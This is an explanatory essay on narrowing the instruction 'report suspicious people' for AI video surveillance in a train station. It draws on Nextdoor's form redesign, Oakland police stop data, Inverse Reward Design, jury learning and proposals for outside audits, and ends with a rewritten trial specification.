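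A guard still decides whether to approach a flagged person, so the biases of software and guards can also multiply. With the 8-minute limit, the software flags members of B about 14 times as often as members of A. If guards approach 80 percent of the people flagged in B but 50 percent of those flagged in A, they approach members of B about 22 times as often.

The operator could compare the alternatives by randomly assigning weeks to guards alone or to guards with software. In each group, she would count the harmless people guards approached, the thefts reported and the thieves caught. Guards should approach about the same number of people in both kinds of week, since otherwise the software could look fairer just because guards approached fewer people. If guards approached fewer harmless members of B in the software weeks, and thefts did not rise, the reply would be right for that station.

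She could also film actors from different groups doing the same things, then show the clips to the guards and the software. This would test whether either treats the same behavior differently depending on the person's group. She would need about 700 clips for each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between flag rates of 10 and 15 percent. The test would not detect the disparity from the 8-minute limit, which arises because the groups wait for different lengths of time, so she would also need the results from the station.

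## Narrowing the objective or declining to deploy

With these test results, the station operator can replace "suspicious" with something narrower, keep the word but limit the actions a flag can lead to, or switch the software off. The two best-documented attempts at narrowing involved people rather than software. In each, an organization changed a form to require people to give a specific reason for suspecting someone.

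### Nextdoor's reporting form

In 2015, journalists reported that users of Nextdoor, an American social network for neighbors, were posting warnings about "suspicious" people based mainly on skin color. BuzzFeed News' *Nextdoor Rolls Out Product Fix It Hopes Will Stem Racial Profiling* credits a local group, Neighbors for Racial Justice, with the idea of replacing the blank text box with questions like those a 911 dispatcher asks. The company planned to have users describe the criminal behavior before the person. Anyone who mentioned race also had to give two other physical details, such as sneakers or a crew cut, according to MPR News' *Social network Nextdoor moves to block racial profiling online* (2016).

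In August 2016, Nextdoor (2016) announced that the best combination of forms had reduced posts containing racial profiling by 75 percent in its test markets. It then introduced the changes in all 110,000 of its neighborhoods.

Splinter's *How Nextdoor reduced racist posts by 75%* describes how the company measured this reduction. Nextdoor tested six versions of the form in some neighborhoods and kept the old form in others. Reviewers from inside and outside the company then rated every post that mentioned race on a scale from "not profiling" to "definitely profiling", without knowing which form the writer had used. Over the previous year, Nextdoor had also added a button for reporting profiling, new guidelines and a warning screen. Those changes probably don't explain the result if the neighborhoods with the old form had them too.

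The weak point is the company's own definition of profiling. The company counted a post as profiling if it described the suspect too thinly or if the behavior wasn't criminal enough. The new form made thin descriptions hard to write, so part of the improvement followed automatically. A user who adds blue jeans and white sneakers to "dark-skinned man" avoids that part of the definition, though neighbors may still go looking for the same man. Reviewers also read only posts that contained a term for race from the company's list, so switching to a code word would have counted as an improvement.

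The number of abandoned posts rose by 50 percent. Nextdoor assumed these would have been offensive, but some may have been reports of real burglaries.

The form works on people by making them stop and think. A vision-language model can fill it in within a second and will probably find some behavior to report. The station operator would still benefit from requiring the model to name a behavior, because a guard can check a claim such as "put his hand in her bag" against the recording and reject the alert if the claim is false.

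### Oakland's question about prior intelligence

*When the Cruiser Lights Come On* (Hetey, Hamedani and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar change in Oakland, California, where the Stanford team helped the police reduce racial disparities in stops. Officers told the researchers that the "vast majority" of their stops relied on prior intelligence, such as a victim's description of a suspect. They estimated the share at 85 to 99 percent, but nobody had counted. The department therefore added a question to the form officers complete after a stop, asking whether the stop was intelligence-led and, if so, what the source was.

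The true share was closer to 20 percent. Hetey and colleagues report that police stopped roughly 32,000 people in the year before the change and fewer than 20,000 in the year after. Stops of Black drivers fell 43 percent, and crime continued to decline.

The timing is less clear in the Oakland Police Department's own figures. This table uses the department's *2016-2018 Racial Impact Report* (2019). It omits the 2016 figure for successful searches because the department changed how it counted them that October.

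| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018, to 19 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 32,569 | 31,528 | 19,900 |
| Black people's share of stops | 62% | 61% | 55% |
| Intelligence-led stops | – | 27% | 31% |
| Searches | 11,668 | 11,360 | 6,779 |
| Searches that found something | – | 22% | 22% |

The data on intelligence-led stops begin on 11 October 2016, but stops fell by only 3 percent in 2017. The large drop came in 2018, the second full year of tracking. Stanford University's *Through Data, a Model for Improving Police Tactics* suggests that tracking these stops "seemed to have a direct impact", but it compares 2018 with 2017, and in both years officers were recording whether a stop was intelligence-led.

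The Oakland Police Department reports that it also shifted toward "precision-based policing" over the same period, with commanders sending officers to deal with a particular problem in a particular place. Commanders were also reviewing stop data every month, and officers were making fewer stops for faulty equipment and expired registrations. Traffic stops account for 81 percent of the decline between 2017 and 2018. The question may have helped bring about some of these changes, and Hetey and colleagues list training and new priorities among the reasons it worked. But the figures don't isolate the question's effect.

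Officers also did not get better at choosing whom to search, since 22 percent of searches found something in both years. They searched about 4,600 fewer people and found something about 1,000 fewer times. Whether the change was worthwhile depends on what officers would have found, but most of the people spared a search had nothing the police were looking for.

The question also has a loophole. According to the Oakland Police Department's *2019 Annual Stop Data Report* (2020), the source can be a named suspect or general information about a recent crime trend in a particular place, as long as it concerns the people involved. In 2019, officers classified 43 percent of their stops of Black people as intelligence-led, compared with 24 percent for white people. Officers may have had better information about the Black people they stopped, or may have collected more information in the neighborhoods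 they already watched most closely.

An Oakland officer could answer "no" and still make the stop. The point score that Goel and colleagues proposed for weapon stops in New York is stricter, because an officer without enough points would not make the stop. The station operator could start with Oakland's version, which costs almost nothing, and have guards record what prompted them each time they approach someone. She would then learn whether they act mostly on hunches before she pays for software to imitate them.

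### Letting the software ask about unfamiliar cases

A form helps only with cases that its writers thought of. For other cases, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a machine treat the objective its designer wrote as evidence of what she wanted, taking into account which situations she had in mind when she wrote it.

In one example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it only on maps with dirt and grass, so she never gives it a penalty for lava. An ordinary robot would drive straight through lava. But an objective with a lava penalty would have produced the same behavior on her test maps, so leaving the penalty out is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

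In the mathematical version, $w^*$ is the list of weights that describes what the designer really wants, $\tilde w$ is the list she wrote down, and $\tilde M$ is the setting she had in mind. The model assumes that she tends to write down weights that lead to good behavior in that setting:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right)$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ describes the robot's average behavior in $\tilde M$ when it follows $\tilde w$, for example how many squares of grass it crosses. The number $\beta$ is larger the better she is assumed to be at writing objectives. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible $w^*$:

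$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M)\,P(w^*)$$

Lava never appears in $\tilde\phi$, so the weight on lava stays as uncertain as before. The robot samples plausible weights and picks the route that does best under the least favorable of them, which leads it around the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on small simulated maps, with no lava in training and 5 percent lava in the test. The cautious robot reliably avoided lava when it could recognize each type of ground, and it also avoided lava when it received only 50 raw measurements per square and no label for lava. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The designer's objective then applied to the classifier's categories, which made it harder for the robot to infer what she wanted and how uncertain that was. Fixed categories can cause trouble for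 a detector too. If it has no category for prayer, it may label a man kneeling to pray as having fallen, and the scoring stage then receives no indication that the case is new.

Suppose a man has been kneeling by the station wall for ten minutes, and the software detects that kneeling is new to it. The operator tested the software only on commuters and bag thefts. Those tests are equally consistent with her wanting staff to check on people like him and with her wanting such people left in peace. The table gives invented values for the software's possible actions.

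| | She wants him left in peace | She wants staff to check on him |
|---|---|---|
| No alert | 0 | 0 |
| Alert | −5 | 10 |
| Ask her first | −1 | 9 |

The worst outcome is 0 without an alert, −5 with one and −1 with a question, so a cautious detector does nothing. But this depends on scoring "no alert" as zero. If "alert" is zero instead, doing nothing scores 5 or −10 and asking scores 4 or −1, so the same caution leads to an alert. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues encountered this problem and tried several reference points. One that suits this case is the best action for each wish. Compared with that, the detector could lose 10 by doing nothing, 5 by sending an alert and only 1 by asking, so it asks.

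A cautious robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids an unexpected pot of gold, and a detector that doesn't flag unfamiliar behavior will miss a new kind of attack. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key to solving this problem, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) extends the method in that direction. But a station is full of unfamiliar behavior. If the software referred one passenger in a thousand to the operator, she would get 100 questions a day and would soon stop reading them. She would have to turn each answer into a rule that covers similar cases.

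The method also assumes that there is one true objective. If the theft officer and the station manager wrote the instruction together but want different things, no single $w^*$ describes what both want, and the answers to the software's questions will depend on which of them is on shift.

### Choosing whose judgment counts

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) starts from that disagreement. Most training data leave it out, because developers keep only the annotators' majority vote. In jury learning, the software predicts how each annotator would label a new case. The deployer chooses what kinds of people sit on a jury, usually of twelve. The software then draws many juries that fit this description, averages the predicted ratings within each one and uses the median jury's result. It also reports the share of juries that would have decided differently.

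Suppose annotators rate from 0 to 4 how strongly staff should intervene, and the software flags anyone whose average rating is above 2. For the street vendor, it predicts ratings of about 3 from shopkeepers in the station, 1.5 from passengers and 0.5 from other street vendors.

| | Shopkeepers | Passengers | Street vendors | Average rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First panel | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2.08 | flag |
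| Second panel | 3 | 6 | 3 | 1.63 | – |

The video and the software are the same for both panels. Gordon and colleagues' system can also search for the smallest change to a panel that would reverse the panel's decision. Here, replacing one shopkeeper on the first panel with a passenger lowers the average to 1.96 and removes the flag on the vendor, which shows an operator that the flag depends on one panel member.

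Gordon and colleagues tested the method on 107,620 online comments, which 17,280 people had rated for toxicity on the same scale. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. The difference was largest for Black annotators, with average errors of 0.65 and 1.12 points. Gordon's team also had online moderators choose juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 juries they could analyze changed about 14 percent of the classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that had divided the annotators more than usual.

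Nobody in this study judged video or people's movements. An operator would need thousands of labeled clips and personal details about the labelers, which creates its own privacy problem. The operator also can't include the views of a group that is missing from the data, and few annotation projects recruit people who sleep in stations.

Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a deployer could fill a jury with bigots, or blame the jury for the deployer's own decision. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that people can object. A jury would therefore settle the definition of "suspicious" only in the sense that somebody has chosen it and the public can find out who.

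### Checks by outsiders

An operator who keeps a broad instruction can let outsiders check how she uses it. *Who watches the AI watching your street?* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a proposal by Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan, for streets with enough cameras to follow people continuously. Before any of the AI's output leaves the system, the operator must declare which cameras it comes from, what period it covers and what it is for. An independent body called the Recorder compares the declaration with the legal rules and logs its decision in a record that is hard to alter. The Recorder never sees the content, so it can't tell whether the declaration is true. Auditors therefore make unannounced checks to compare declarations with what the operator released.

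Fujii's test for the penalties is that misuse should not pay. If auditors check a share $a$ of all declarations, the penalty is $S$ and the benefit of misuse is $B$, this requires

$$aS > B$$

If auditors check 2 percent of declarations, deterring misuse worth \$500 requires a penalty above \$25,000. If they recognize only half of the false declarations they check, the penalty has to be twice as high.

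Zorz notes that an operator could bypass the system without leaving a record, that the Recorder could fall under the influence of those it oversees, and that the system would enforce even discriminatory rules. Vague purposes are another weakness. If an operator declares that it needs footage to find a missing child, an auditor can discover that it used the footage for something else, but almost anything released would fit a declared purpose of "suspicious behavior".

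American police departments already keep logs of their license-plate searches. The camera company Flock Safety is giving all its customers a tool that flags abnormal searches, and it cites the officers caught misusing its cameras as proof that the tool works. The ACLU replies that without knowing how many officers misuse the system, nobody can tell whether the tool catches 95 percent of them or 5 percent. The ACLU also reports that officers got past an earlier filter by entering "hehehe" as the reason for a search.

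Police in Bluffton, South Carolina, now use AI to review Flock camera searches and alert supervisors to possible misuse, according to *S.C. Police Use AI to Detect Misuse of Flock Camera Searches* (2026). Their supervisors need a definition of misuse for the same reasons the station operator needs a definition of "suspicious". An outside auditor could measure the tool's catch rate by having a few officers run improper searches on their own cars and counting how many it flags.

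Storage limits depend less on trust, because nobody can misuse a deleted recording. Flock's new standard storage period is one week, and the company says about 90 percent of searches take place within a week of the recording. The ACLU recommends 48 hours and warns that a new option for preserving evidence could keep data indefinitely if it saves everything a search covers.

Published error rates would let passengers judge the software, but whoever publishes them can choose a flattering definition of success. Hamburg's hit rate changed by a factor of eleven depending on what counted as a hit. The operator should therefore publish the counts behind the rate: the number of alerts, what staff found each time, how many harmless people they approached, and how many thefts the software missed. She also needs to decide in advance at what numbers she would switch the software off.

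### A rewritten instruction for the station

The operator could combine several of these remedies in a trial that starts in January 2027. The original instruction was "Report suspicious people."

| | Original instruction | Rewritten instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "Suspicious people" | A hand takes something out of a bag that another person is carrying |
| Place | Not stated | Ticket hall and platforms |
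| Evidence | Not stated | A clip that shows the hand, the item and the bag. Faces, clothing and length of stay don't count |
| Permitted response | Not stated | Staff watch the clip and may ask the bag's owner if anything is missing. They stop or search nobody unless the clip clearly shows a theft or the owner confirms one |
| Error limits | Not stated | At most 20 false alerts a day, and at least half of reported bag thefts detected |
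| Appeal | Not stated | Anyone whom staff approach gets the alert number and can have an outsider review the clip, which the station keeps for 14 days |
| End date | Not stated | 30 June 2027, unless an outside reviewer confirms that the software met both limits |

With 100,000 passengers and one bag theft a day, a detector that only just meets both limits produces 20 false alerts a day and one correct alert every two days, so 2.4 percent of its alerts are correct. If a theft is valued at \$1,000, the threshold rule justifies responding to these alerts only if a false alarm costs less than \$25. A short question to the bag's owner meets this condition, but a search does not. Asking the owner also means that staff speak to the possible victim first, so a father who took a snack from his daughter's backpack is unlikely to have to explain himself to a guard.

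Six months should produce about 180 reported thefts, enough to measure a detection rate of around 50 percent to within about 7 percentage points. The reviewer can also examine about 3,600 false alerts for differences between groups.

The software may well fail this trial. The limit of 20 false alerts requires a false positive rate of 0.02 percent, and Matthias Marx told Berlin's parliament that current research is far from achieving even 0.03 percent on real footage. If the software fails, the operator should switch it off and spend the money on guards. If she and her staff can't agree on what to write in the first row, she should not start the trial.

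Under the rewrite, the software no longer reports the traveler, the rough sleeper, the vendor or the tourist. That spares the traveler a pointless conversation, but staff would get no alert if the rough sleeper stopped breathing or the tourist was suicidal. The software flags the pickpocket only if a camera has a clear view of his hand, and only once he has started stealing. A guard like McFadden might have noticed him earlier. Half the thefts may go undetected even if the trial succeeds. Storing clips for 14 days is also a compromise, because deleting them sooner would protect privacy but leave people who appeal with no evidence.

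Some critics would refuse even this version because it still analyzes the movements of 100,000 people to find one thief, and the operator could restore the old instruction by typing a sentence. An end date is only partial protection, since the French parliament has repeatedly extended its trial of event detection. The critics' case would be even stronger at a place like Kottbusser Tor, where the limit on responses would not bind police because they can search anyone without a reason. Critics could also ask whether passengers have started to avoid the station, which a survey of opinions alone would not reveal. Fujii counts people as accepting surveillance only if they have not changed their routes or other behavior because of it.

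Defenders of these systems would refuse the rewrite if the police had warned of an attack on the station. A missed attack would do far more harm than any number of false alarms, and nobody could say in advance what the attacker would do. They might also refuse to publish the row on evidence, because thieves who read it would learn to hide their hands under a coat. A station with frequent suicide attempts would have little use for a rule about bags. It would need a separate specification, with its own event, error limits and staff trained to talk to someone in distress.
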